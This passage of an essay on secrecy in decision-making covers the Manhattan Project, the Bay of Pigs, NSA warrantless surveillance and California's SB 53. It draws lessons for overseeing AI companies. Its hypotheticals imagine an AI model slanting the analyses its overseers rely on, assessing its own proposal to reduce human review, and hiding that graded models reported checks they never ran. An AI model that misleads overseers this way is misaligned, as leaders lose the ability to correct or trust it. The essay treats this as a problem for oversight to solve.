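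The physicist Leo Szilard, one of the seven members of Franck's committee, then tried to reach the president directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers at the Chicago laboratory asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the surrender terms in detail and had refused them. The petition opens, "Discoveries of which the people of the United States are not aware".

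Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it to Groves through Kenneth Nichols, one of Groves's officers. Groves kept it until August, after the strike order had gone out. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves had been looking for evidence against Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask about a meeting, as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* documents.

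The simplified calculation in the first section treated speaking up as a single step, but Szilard's petition had to pass through four people. If each had been 70% likely to pass it on promptly (an invented figure), it would have had only a 24% chance of reaching Stimson in time. The real odds were worse because one of the four was the general whose plan the petition challenged.

Even if Truman had read the petition, he might well have gone ahead. The scientific panel had already heard the case for a demonstration and hadn't changed its mind. But the petition shows that 70 people with relevant knowledge could object in writing, through the approved channel, without the president finding out.

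### The bomb Germany didn't have

Fear that Germany would build a bomb first had helped to justify the project and its secrecy. Groves sent a team called the Alsos Mission to Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 its head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that the Germans had no bomb and probably wouldn't build one any time soon, according to the Nuclear Museum. His team had found documents at Strasbourg eight months before the first American test, and he later called them irrefutable evidence (U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*).

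The work continued, and the planners had a new reason for it, since they expected to use the bomb on Japan. The project spent about $485 million between December 1944 and July 1945, more than a fifth of its total spending up to the end of 1946, according to monthly figures that a reader posted under Wellerstein's article on the workforce. In August 1945, a late draft of a radio address for Truman still included this claim about America's enemies: "We now know they were close to finding it." Its drafters either hadn't heard about Goudsmit's finding or preferred a more dramatic account.

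### What Truman thought Hiroshima was

Truman did make one choice about the targets when he agreed to spare Kyoto. The Target Committee had put the city at the top of its list in May, and Groves kept pressing to bomb it. Stimson wanted to spare it because of its cultural importance, and Truman sided with him at the Potsdam Conference in July.

In his 2025 book *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein argues that Truman seriously misunderstood that conversation. As Ross summarises the argument in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima to save Kyoto, and Truman concluded that he had chosen a military target over a civilian one. Both cities had war industries and mostly civilian populations. Wellerstein also thinks that the bombing of Nagasaki surprised Truman.

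On this reading, Truman and Stimson each thought they had agreed, but they understood the agreement differently. The main evidence is the journal Truman kept at Potsdam. On 25 July he wrote that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and not at women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one". He added, "He and I are in accord." Stimson's diary for the previous day also records that Truman agreed emphatically.

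Five drafts of Truman's 9 August radio address also survive, and the second through fifth describe Hiroshima as "purely a military base". On 8 August the first damage reports reached Washington, and Stimson showed Truman an aerial photograph of the ruined city. The speech Truman delivered left out the word "purely". On 10 August he stopped the atomic bombing and told his cabinet that he didn't like the idea of killing "all those kids".

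Wellerstein has found no evidence from the time that Truman saw the final strike order, which Stimson and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, approved. He told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that most historians assume Truman saw it. He also concedes that some of Truman's conversations about the bomb undoubtedly went unrecorded, so the lack of a document is only weak evidence that Truman didn't see the order.

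### The case against a misunderstanding

Historians were arguing about Truman's role long before this book. Burr notes that Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman made "a real decision" by choosing between various forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the bomb would be used, and Robert S. Norris calls his decision one "not to override previous plans". Wellerstein's view is close to Bernstein's and Norris's. It is harder to reconcile with Alperovitz's, though a president could have valued the bomb as a way to pressure Moscow without knowing much about its targets.

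The phrase "a military base" in the speech may instead have been public relations, because War Department officials wanted public statements to stress the military character of American targets. The journal is stronger evidence because Truman wrote it before the bombing. But he didn't usually keep a diary, and he may have meant this one as material for a later public account.

Truman had also received some hints about the target. If Stimson passed on the committee's whole consensus on 6 June, Truman heard about the workers' houses. That same day Stimson told him he feared that the air force would leave Japan too thoroughly bombed for the new weapon to "show its strength". Truman laughed and said he understood. He could have concluded from this that the target would be a city, but he might also have remembered the phrase "a vital war plant" and thought of a military objective.

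The description also had some basis in fact. Kuznick accepts that Hiroshima had some military significance, as a naval base and an army headquarters, but stresses that the planners aimed at the civilian part of the city. The Cipher Brief's review *The Burden of the Bomb* finds Wellerstein's case about the targets strong. His reading of the incomplete records is plausible, and it explains the sudden change in Truman's language better than the public relations account does.

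If this account is right, Truman didn't understand that Hiroshima was a city, even though no one told him an outright lie about it. Stimson's reasons for sparing Kyoto were real, and Hiroshima did contain a base. The error came from emphasis, much as a summary can mislead by leaving out two odd test runs. Dozens of people, including everyone on the Target Committee, knew that Hiroshima was a city and could have corrected Truman, but they didn't know what he believed.

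Byrnes may be an exception. He had sat on the Interim Committee, and Truman noted discussing the radio address with Byrnes. Yet the word "purely" survived several drafts. Byrnes may never have seen that line, or he may have thought it was useful, since a person with the knowledge and access to correct a mistake can still prefer to leave it alone.

Wellerstein has also attributed the mistake to Truman's lack of curiosity about nuclear matters, so the small circle was not the only cause. Truman never asked how many civilians lived in Hiroshima, and a larger group of advisers would have helped only if one of them had told him without being asked.

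### What the secrecy achieved

Secrecy mattered because until late 1944 the Americans believed they might be in a race with Germany, and a public debate would have told the enemy what they were building. It also made the project faster by excluding people like Engel. Atomic Archive calls the secrecy a blessing in disguise because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics.

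The secrecy still failed to exclude the Soviet Union, whose agents, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, passed on details of the bomb. Kokotajlo's essay points out that the project was hidden better from Congress than from the Soviet government. In 1944 the project's internal history claimed that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

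Fuchs's spying counts against having fewer compartments, because he worked at the laboratory where scientists talked most freely. But he was a spy with a technical job, and telling Truman that Hiroshima was a city or giving Truman Szilard's petition would not have given Fuchs any more secrets to pass on.

### An adviser that is also the secret

The comparison with an AI company has limits. Most of the bomb's builders didn't know what they were building, but people at an AI company do. Truman was also a wartime president with legal authority over the weapon, while AI executives work under different laws and can lose staff to a rival.

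The largest difference between the Manhattan Project and an AI project is that the bomb gave no advice. Truman got his information from people who disagreed with each other. He took a position on Kyoto because Stimson and Groves disagreed about it and their dispute reached him. In an AI project, the system under discussion could write the equivalents of the general's target assessment, the secretary's briefing and the summary of the scientists' objections. If all three were biased in the same direction, the person in charge might never learn of the disagreement.

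An AI adviser could also have prevented this mistake. Truman could have asked it privately what kind of place Hiroshima was and had an answer in seconds, without another expert needing a security clearance. He could have learned almost as much from an atlas, but only if he had suspected that he needed to check one.

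## The Bay of Pigs and its planning circle

Unlike Truman, who asked few questions about Hiroshima, President John F. Kennedy asked many about a secret plan to invade Cuba in 1961, but most of the answers came from the people who had written the plan. On 17 April about 1,500 Cuban exiles, trained and armed by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to bring down Fidel Castro's government. Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

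Two secret inquiries followed. General Maxwell Taylor led one for the president, and its findings appear in memoranda by the Cuba Study Group (1961). The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, led the other, and he and his staff interviewed about 125 employees. Kirkpatrick concluded in *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (1961) that the agency had never subjected the project to a cold appraisal by people outside it.

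### From guerrilla teams to an invasion

The plan President Dwight Eisenhower approved in March 1960 was modest. Its military part was to train small teams of exiles and slip them into Cuba to lead a resistance movement. But air drops to the resistance kept failing, Castro received large shipments of Soviet-bloc arms, and his police got better at catching agents. The planners responded by turning most of the teams into a small army. The project's estimated cost rose from $4.4 million to more than $46 million, and the CIA branch that ran it grew from 40 people to 588.

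Kennedy wanted to remove Castro through an operation that the world could not trace to the United States. On 11 March 1961 he rejected a landing near the town of Trinidad as too conspicuous. Four days later the CIA proposed landing at the Bay of Pigs instead, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*.

Trinidad was close to mountains where a beaten force could have carried on as guerrillas, while swamps surrounded the new site. On 29 March Kennedy asked whether the exiles could still disappear into the countryside if they failed. Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations and was the driving force behind the plan, told him they would have to withdraw. Yet the Taylor inquiry found that the president and his senior officials were greatly influenced by the belief that the exiles could fall back on guerrilla warfare when they approved the landing. They had discussed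 the plan in meetings without considering written operational plans or recording their decisions, so a spoken correction could easily get lost.

The exiles heard little about the fallback. The CIA's *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1961) explains that before the landing, instructors and the brigade's leaders agreed not to discuss it with anyone below battalion commander, to avoid "defeatist talk".

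### Who knew and who didn't

Jake Esterline ran the project, and Marine Colonel Jack Hawkins ran its military side. Above them were Bissell, CIA director Allen Dulles, and Dulles's deputy, General Charles Cabell. Kennedy considered the plan with a small group that included Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, and General Lyman Lemnitzer, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

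Some of the government's best-placed analysts belonged to neither group. Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House aide, wrote in his memoir *A Thousand Days* (1965) that nobody officially told Robert Amory, the head of the CIA's analysts, about the invasion. Amory had taken part in amphibious landings during the Second World War. Roger Hilsman, the head of intelligence at the State Department, found out by chance and asked Rusk to let his Cuba specialists study whether Cubans would rise up. Rusk refused, saying that only a few people were supposed to know.

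The project was also divided internally. One section collected intelligence from Cuba, but for security reasons its chief never had access to the project's war room. He wasn't cleared to see aerial photographs and wasn't invited to staff meetings. In the final weeks, his section couldn't read the cables that Hawkins's section received from its own agents.

Kirkpatrick also writes that Bissell's chief of operations received at least two explicit warnings that the project was "perilously mismanaged" but declined to get involved.

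### The planners judge their own plan

The invasion's success depended on whether Cubans would revolt once the exiles landed. Kirkpatrick traced the official answer to that question to a unit of four officers and a few secretaries in Hawkins's section. The unit interpreted reports from across the government for the invasion plans its own section was preparing. He thought its members were too involved to be objective, and that a senior analyst with no stake in the landing should have done the work.

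Estimates of support grew as the landing approached. A planning paper of 11 March put the number at about 1,200 guerrillas and 1,000 others engaged in conspiracy and sabotage. A paper of 12 April gave "nearly 7,000 insurgents", a term that Kirkpatrick thought included people who might revolt or who merely opposed Castro. Meanwhile, agents' reports described arrests and shrinking guerrilla bands. The original plan was to help a resistance movement, but the final plan relied on the landing to create one, against an army of 32,000 and a militia of 200,000.

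According to Kirkpatrick, studies by the CIA's own analysts already contained clear warnings. He blamed haste, exhaustion and momentum for the failure to stop and reconsider. The exiles were restless, Guatemala wanted them to leave, and the rainy season was coming.

### "A fair chance"

The military review in early February should have provided an independent check. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the Trinidad plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". They added that the supply arrangements were marginal at best, and that Castro's army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless the exiles received substantial reinforcements or a popular uprising broke out. The Chiefs had only second- and third-hand reports of how well the exiles could fight.

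Their information about the invasion force came from a single briefing on 31 January. According to a timeline by the A-Mark Foundation, the planners prepared for the briefing the day before, at a session where they rated the landing force's chance of holding its initial area as "very high".

The Chiefs also relied on the CIA's estimate of Castro's air defences, even though they were checking the CIA's plan. They warned that the air strikes could fail if Cuba had jets, but dismissed the risk because their list of Cuban aircraft, based on that estimate, included none. Castro did have a few T-33 jet trainers, which proved deadly against the exiles' old bombers.

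The wording of the Chiefs' assessment also caused trouble. It used the word "fair" without giving a number. General David Gray, who led the review, told the journalist Peter Wyden for *Bay of Pigs* (1979) that "fair" had meant about a 30% chance. Bundy's notes of a White House meeting on 8 February show that it was Bissell who told Kennedy the Chiefs thought the plan had a fair chance. Nine days later, a CIA paper for the president said the exiles had "a good chance of overthrowing Castro".

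The Chiefs then sent three officers to inspect the exiles in Guatemala. According to the Taylor inquiry's narrative, the officers put the odds against achieving surprise at about 85 to 15, and the air evaluation was that the attack would fail without it. Together, these judgments imply at most a 15% chance of success. The Chiefs still told McNamara that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success". The officers may have been too pessimistic about surprise, since the fleet apparently reached Cuba undetected, but McNamara could not have guessed their odds from what the Chiefs told him.

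The Bay of Pigs plan got less scrutiny. The Joint Chiefs preferred the Trinidad plan but called this one feasible, and the Taylor inquiry found that they gave the impression of approving it despite their reservations. A participant said in testimony printed in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* that at this stage "there was no plan—only concepts".

### The planners' defence

The planners blamed the failure on Kennedy's decision on the evening of 16 April to cancel the next morning's air strikes. Without those strikes, they argued, the exiles lost control of the air before anyone could find out whether Cubans would revolt. Dulles and Admiral Arleigh Burke made a similar argument in a footnote to the Taylor inquiry's narrative. Both men sat on the inquiry and were judging their own work, since Dulles ran the CIA and Burke was one of the Joint Chiefs.

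The defence has some merit. The inquiry as a whole thought the cancellation was probably the most damaging of the many limits Washington had put on the exiles' air force. But control of the air would not have created an uprising. Kirkpatrick pointed out that Castro's police arrested tens of thousands of suspects right after the first air raid on 15 April, and he thought 1,500 men might eventually have lost even if the landing had succeeded.

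The planners also cited the Joint Chiefs' approval. The Chiefs answered that they had heard the final plan only orally, regarded the operation as the CIA's, and had accepted its assurances that many insurgents would join the exiles. The planners were therefore relying on a judgment based on information they had supplied themselves.

A draft CIA history calls Kirkpatrick's report "a thinly veiled attempt" to blame Bissell. Few people could judge for themselves, because the report stayed in a safe in the CIA director's office until 1998, according to Scout Archives' *The Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation and Associated Documents*.

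### Groupthink and political calculation

The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known explanation of the decision in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He used "groupthink" to mean that members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives realistically. One of his main examples was Schlesinger, who had opposed the invasion in memos to Kennedy but said little at the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. Senator William Fulbright spoke against the plan at a meeting on 4 April, but the president's other advisers there supported it.

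People closer to the operation also held back. By their own later accounts, Esterline and Hawkins told Bissell shortly before the invasion that they wanted to resign because the changes had ruined the plan, and he persuaded them to stay. When asked to evaluate the exile brigade, Hawkins replied in a telegram on 13 April that he was confident it could overthrow Castro. State Department historians say the telegram largely removed Kennedy's remaining doubts. On 16 April, Esterline and Hawkins warned Bissell that cancelling the air strikes would be disastrous. Rusk offered to let Bissell and Cabell telephone the president about the cancellation, but both men declined.

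Roderick Kramer (1998), in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, used records released since Janis wrote to argue that political calculation explains the decision better than Janis's groupthink theory. On this view, Kennedy knew about the doubts but feared the consequences of cancelling. According to the A-Mark Foundation timeline, Bissell had warned that exiles sent home would "provide honey for the press bees". Kennedy also feared being accused of throwing away the last good chance to remove Castro. The Taylor inquiry's interim findings, in the State Department's *Meeting with President on May 16, 1961* (1961), mention the pressure to use the brigade quickly or disband it.

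Politics explains well why Kennedy wanted to approve the landing, and why he kept making it less conspicuous instead of canceling it. But a public defeat would also hurt him politically, so politics doesn't explain why he thought a quieter landing could work. He needed encouraging evidence to believe that, and the planners supplied it.

Groupthink has a different limitation because it concerns only the people in the room. Rusk had refused to let Hilsman's specialists study the plan, so they weren't suppressing doubts to keep the peace. If Kennedy had asked Schlesinger to argue against the invasion at every meeting, he would have heard more objections, but Schlesinger couldn't have supplied the specialists' analysis. Bringing in the specialists would have filled that gap, but it wouldn't have made Hawkins tell the president what he had told Bissell.

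### The missile crisis of October 1962

Eighteen months later, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy again worked in secret with a small group of advisers, later known as ExComm, for six days before he told the public. Janis used the episode as an example of how a similar group could avoid groupthink.

Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely. The advisers split into teams that wrote competing papers, one for a naval blockade and one for air strikes, then exchanged them and looked for faults. The group also included Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy leaned towards air strikes on the first day but eventually chose the blockade, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles.

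The Cuban missile crisis suggests that a leader can organise dissent inside a small circle and still keep a secret. But the comparison with the Bay of Pigs is imperfect, because the photographs came from analysts who had no invasion plan to defend, and nobody in the circle had spent a year preparing one option while an army of exiles waited for a decision.

Debate also couldn't reveal facts that no one in the room knew. The Soviet Union had more than 40,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, as well as short-range nuclear weapons that ExComm didn't know were there. When Kennedy secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement, he told only a few of his advisers, so most of ExComm couldn't examine that decision.

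### An AI that evaluates its own proposal

Adding Amory and Hilsman to the Bay of Pigs circle would have done little to weaken secrecy. Both men already handled highly classified intelligence, and American newspapers had been reporting on the exiles' training for more than three months. Kirkpatrick called the idea that the United States could still plausibly deny its role "a pathetic illusion".

An AI that both recommends a course of action and evaluates it would be in the planners' position. Suppose a developer's model proposes to run more of the company's experiments with less human review, and then writes the risk assessment. If leaders ask a committee to check the assessment, but the committee gets all its facts from the model's summary, it could reason carefully and still miss an important fact, as the Joint Chiefs missed the jets. At least one member would need to read the original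 test results or run a test independently.

The leaders could also copy the method of October 1962 and ask the model for the strongest case against its own proposal. This would be quick and might raise useful objections, but the same model would write both papers and could omit the same fact from both.

The comparison may be unfair to the AI, because the CIA's planners were exhausted and had spent a year on the project, while a model may have no attachment to a plan it proposed an hour ago. A company could test this by giving the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, telling some that the plan was the model's own and others that it came from a rival. If their assessments differed, the leaders would know to discount the model's opinion of its own work. Matching assessments would not rule out a flaw that every copy missed.

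Kennedy's reviewers could also have helped him more without anyone else learning the secret. Gray could have written "30%" instead of "fair" in the paper and reported that estimate to the president in person.

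## The secret legal review of NSA surveillance after 2001

Under President George W. Bush, one lawyer vouched for a secret surveillance programme for a year and a half. New lawyers then examined the same programme and reached a different answer. This comes closer than the Bay of Pigs to showing how a decision changes when different people review it, because nobody can rerun the Bay of Pigs with the excluded analysts in the room.

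On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President Bush told the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to start collecting certain calls and emails without a court order. The President's Surveillance Program, codenamed Stellar Wind, covered the content of some international communications and vast amounts of metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 generally required a special court to approve this kind of surveillance first.

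The main public record of the programme's legal review is *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. It is part of a larger report by the inspectors general of five agencies. The whole report was secret until April 2015, when the government released part of it, according to the office.

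### One lawyer

Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, told investigators that Bush wanted the programme kept a "close hold". Bush personally decided whether anyone who wasn't involved in running it could be given access. Until late May 2003, only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI had access. They were Attorney General John Ashcroft, James Baker, whose office handled applications to the FISA court, and John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president and government agencies on the law. Only Yoo worked on whether the programme was legal.

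Yoo's boss, Jay Bybee, didn't know the project existed. Two deputies normally checked each OLC opinion before it went to the head of the office. Yoo's opinion of 2 November 2001, the first to address the actual programme, came four weeks after the programme began. Yoo wrote in it that it had not gone through the usual review because the subject was sensitive and time was short. His October 2002 opinion didn't go through the review either, but this time he cited only secrecy.

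According to Gonzales, Yoo asked colleagues for help with particular legal points without telling them what the work was for. They could check those points, but not tell him if he had missed a more important one.

Yoo left out at least two relevant legal authorities. He argued that Congress had never clearly said that FISA limited the president's power over national security surveillance, but he didn't mention a section of FISA that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. That section suggests that Congress had considered wartime and set a limit. He also left out the Supreme Court's *Youngstown* decision, which struck down President Truman's seizure of steel plants during the Korean War and is a leading case on conflicts between presidents and Congress.

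### Who could not read the opinions

The NSA's lawyers were well placed to check whether Yoo had described the programme correctly. Its general counsel, Robert Deitz, asked to see Yoo's opinion a few weeks after the programme started. David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's counsel, refused, but read him a paragraph or two over a secure phone line. Addington later also would not give the opinions to the NSA's inspector general, who wanted them for an audit.

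Deitz still told the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, that he thought the programme was legal. Another senior NSA lawyer saw no need to read the opinions, because his main concern was whether "Justice was comfortable with it". The Justice Department, in turn, relied on one man's understanding of what the NSA did. Jack Goldsmith, who later ran OLC, thought the NSA's lawyers might have caught Yoo's mistakes early if they had seen his work.

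Baker had found out about the programme without being officially told. An FBI colleague mentioned that something "spooky" was going on, and then Baker saw a FISA application with odd passages that the FBI wouldn't explain. Daniel Levin, an aide to Ashcroft and to the FBI director, pressed the White House to brief Baker. The White House also resisted telling the FISA court, but agreed to brief a single judge after Baker refused to handle an application containing information from the programme.

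Baker had independent evidence and a way to force a response, but he was protecting the court's applications. The legal analysis was still Yoo's.

### Renewal every few weeks

Bush issued 43 authorizations, each lasting roughly 30 to 45 days. Before each renewal, the director of central intelligence described the current terrorist threats, and he and the defence secretary recommended continuing. OLC checked whether the threat still justified searches without warrants. The attorney general then certified the authorization "as to form and legality", and Bush signed it. Steven Bradbury, who later headed OLC, said the intervals were short mainly to make officials review the programme often.

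The first renewals produced changes. Addington pointed out to Hayden that the original wording let the NSA intercept calls made entirely within the United States. Hayden didn't want that power, so Addington removed it. Bush approved another change in January 2002. The collection standard stayed the same through the next 18 renewals.

Ashcroft had approved the programme on the day he learned of it. He told Levin that someone had "pushed" the paper in front of him. By December 2003 he had certified it about 20 times. In April 2003 Yoo, the lawyer who had written the opinions supporting the programme, certified an authorization himself.

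For each renewal, officials had to assess whether the country was still in danger, but nobody had to check again whether Yoo had described the programme correctly.

### New readers

When Yoo left in May 2003, another OLC deputy, Patrick Philbin, took over. Addington told him that Philbin and Ashcroft were the only Justice officials supposed to take part in renewals, and that he shouldn't discuss the programme with Baker. Philbin, who had specialised in telecommunications law, read Yoo's opinions and visited the NSA three times that summer to learn how the programme worked. He noticed the missing section of FISA, then found errors in Yoo's summary of the programme, and decided to redo the analysis from scratch.

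In August Philbin told Ashcroft that the reasoning was flawed but the conclusions were probably right, so Ashcroft could keep signing. Philbin worked alone until November, when the White House gave Goldsmith, OLC's new head, access to the programme. Addington would have been happy to leave Goldsmith out, and agreed to forward the request for his access only after Philbin argued that a new opinion would lack credibility without Goldsmith. Goldsmith was the fifth Justice official outside the FBI to gain access in more than two years. After a five-minute briefing he said the programme didn't seem so bad, but he changed his mind within three weeks of studying it.

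Even then, Goldsmith advised Ashcroft to sign in December and again in January, because he hadn't concluded that the programme was illegal. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, joined the circle in February 2004 after weeks of requests from Goldsmith. Comey later explained the lawyers' caution. OLC looks for the best reading of the law when the government is considering an action, but once the action is under way, it asks only whether there are reasonable arguments for continuing. A programme that began without proper review therefore faced an easier test later.

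The White House prompted the closest check. On 5 March, Gonzales asked for a letter saying that Yoo's opinions "covered the program". To answer, Goldsmith and Philbin had to compare what Yoo had described with what the NSA was doing, and they found that the two didn't match. Goldsmith said this was when the "presumption in favor of legality flipped". Gonzales thought the opinions did cover the programme, because Yoo had approved broader activities than the NSA carried out.

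### March 2004

Ashcroft had fallen seriously ill on 4 March, three hours after Comey explained the problems to him over lunch. Comey took over his powers. On 9 March he told Cheney and other officials that he could support only part of the programme. Cheney warned that Comey was risking thousands of lives.

The next day, the White House briefed eight congressional leaders without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales recorded that the leaders favoured continuing the programme, though three of them later disputed his account. That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, Bush's chief of staff, took the new authorization to Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft objected to parts of the programme and said that Comey now had the authority to decide. According to notes by the FBI director, Robert Mueller, Ashcroft also complained that the White House's strict compartmentalization had kept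 him from getting the advice he needed.

Bush renewed the programme on 11 March with Gonzales's certification instead of the attorney general's. Hayden agreed to keep running it for three reasons: the congressional leaders supported it, the Justice Department had approved it for two and a half years, and the NSA's lawyers considered it legal. These checks were less independent than they appeared, because the leaders had heard about the department's objections only from officials who wanted to continue, the past approvals depended on Yoo, and the NSA's general counsel had never been allowed to read Yoo's opinions.

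Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and Comey believed Mueller and several others would also resign. Faced with this, the White House changed the programme that spring to fit the department's new analysis. Goldsmith completed a new opinion on 6 May. In July the FISA court took over authorizing the bulk collection of email metadata, and the whole programme was under FISA by January 2007.

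### Was it a natural experiment?

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that relying on one lawyer had made it harder for the department to produce a thorough and factually accurate analysis. The change of reviewers comes close to a natural experiment, but several other things changed too.

A narrower view of presidential power would explain less of the new lawyers' disagreement with Yoo than one might expect. Yoo had recommended Goldsmith for the job. Goldsmith's May 2004 opinion argued that Congress had effectively exempted the surveillance from FISA when it authorised force against al-Qaeda. As a last resort, it argued that FISA would otherwise intrude on the president's wartime powers, which was close to Yoo's own position. Whether Yoo had described the NSA's activities accurately was a question of fact that did not depend on views of presidential power.

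Timing probably mattered more. Yoo wrote his first opinion when officials feared a second wave of attacks, while Philbin had a summer to study the programme. Philbin also expected Congress to examine it one day, which gave him a reason to be careful.

Philbin may have been unusual as well. Goldsmith guessed that 99 out of 100 lawyers in Philbin's position would have relied on the existing opinions, in which case a typical replacement would have changed nothing. Agreement among the new reviewers may also have rested on less scrutiny than it seemed. Comey said that Paul Clement, the deputy solicitor general, agreed with the new analysis "one hundred percent", but Bradbury said Clement had reviewed it only briefly and thought it sounded reasonable.

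Philbin replaced Yoo, so the number of lawyers working on the analysis hardly changed at first. He found serious flaws on his own because he had access to the NSA, relevant expertise and no earlier opinion to defend. Goldsmith and Comey helped with the analysis, but their authority also mattered, because Ashcroft had kept signing off on the programme for months after Philbin first warned him, and the White House changed it only when senior officials were ready to resign.

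Yoo's work on another top-secret project, the interrogation of detainees, is a reason not to rely too heavily on the number of lawyers involved. At least three OLC lawyers took part, including Bybee and Philbin, and Yoo regularly consulted lawyers elsewhere in the government. Goldsmith also withdrew the best-known opinion from that project in 2004. The lawyers who took part had worked with Yoo or supervised him, unlike someone who reviews a finished opinion later and had no part in writing it.

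The surviving account may also favour the newcomers, because Yoo, Ashcroft and Card declined to speak to the investigators and Addington's office never replied to their request.

### The case for secrecy

Gonzales told the Senate in 2006 that Bush controlled access himself because the programme was so important. In *War by Other Means* (2006), Yoo wrote that the security demands of the war on terrorism had changed some of OLC's usual procedures. He admitted that this put him in a difficult position because he couldn't discuss some matters with his superiors or draw on the rest of the office. Gonzales said Ashcroft had called the restrictions "inconvenient" but had never given him the impression that they made the legal advice worse.

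Officials had good reason to fear exposure, because terrorists who learned what the NSA could intercept might have changed how they communicated. According to Gonzales's notes, Tom Daschle, the Senate minority leader, thought Congress could not pass a law on the programme without making it very public.

That is a strong argument against open debate, but it does little to justify excluding Bybee, who was already working on the interrogation project. The NSA was also clearing staff at three agencies to run the programme. The NSA's general counsel already knew about the surveillance, so showing him Yoo's opinions would have revealed only the legal argument for it.

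Secrecy also hampered the programme, according to a *New York Times* account of the declassified report quoted in Roll Call's *Declassified Report Questions Value of Warrantless Wiretaps* (2015). FBI agents received leads without being told where they came from or why the people involved were suspects. According to the same account, many intelligence officials later struggled to name an attack the programme had stopped.

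### Twenty approvals of one analysis

An AI company could repeat Ashcroft's mistake without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose three executives let a model run experiments with less human review, relying on the model's own analysis, and renew the permission every month after reading an updated version of that analysis. After 20 months, the company's directors might believe that the analysis has passed 20 checks.

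The repetition may add little, as an invented example shows. Suppose the analysis contains a flaw, and there is a 60% chance that a given reviewer cannot recognise it, perhaps because she never sees the raw data. If she can recognise it, she has a 30% chance of catching it each time she reads the analysis.

| Who reviews the analysis | Chance that someone catches the flaw |
|---|---|
| One person, once | 12% |
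| One person, 20 times | 40% |
| Two independent people, 20 times each | 64% |
| 20 independent people, once each | 92% |

Rereading the analysis, however often, can't raise the first reviewer's chance of noticing the slant above 40%. Repeated opportunities to notice a persistent slant therefore help only people who can recognise it.

The company could do better by periodically replacing one of the three executives with someone who had no part in the earlier approvals. The new executive would need the test logs as well as the model's analysis, just as Philbin needed to visit the NSA. A new version of the model may not be a good substitute, because it might treat the earlier approvals as evidence.

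The company should also ask her, as Gonzales accidentally asked Goldsmith, whether the analysis describes what the system is doing now. If it doesn't, she should judge the permission as if it were a new request.

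## Laws on disclosing the internal use of AI

Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith could correct the legal analysis of the NSA's surveillance only after the White House let them read it. A disclosure law can force a company to inform someone outside the decision circle. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53) is one such law. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to the developers of the most powerful AI models.

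*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach of California's frontier AI law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies ways to check their claims. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues instead that the law only makes companies disclose their intentions and doesn't verify that they comply.

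To test this, suppose eight executives must choose how to train their company's next model. They ask the current model to compare two plans, and it recommends the cheaper one, in which AI systems grade nearly all of the new model's practice work. Human graders had often disagreed with the AI graders in a pilot, which the current model's analysis attributes to human inconsistency. In fact, the AI graders had been passing work in which the model being graded reported checks it had never run. The executives adopt the plan, and the engineers who carry it out get instructions but never see the analysis.

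### Is a misleading analysis a catastrophic risk?

The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that develops such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. We assume that the executives' company qualifies.

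Most of those duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development or use of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
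- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The misleading analysis doesn't meet this definition by itself, because it injures nobody and writing one isn't on the list. One could argue that a model evades control when it steers the people who control it, but there would still have to be a risk of harm on the required scale.

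The better argument is that if careless grading teaches the next model to hide its failures, that model might later evade control and cause a disaster. The definition covers risks from development, so the disaster needn't have happened yet. But the risk must be foreseeable, and the executives don't know what the graders got wrong. A court might hold them to what a careful company would have known, though the case would reach a court only if somebody discovered the grading errors.

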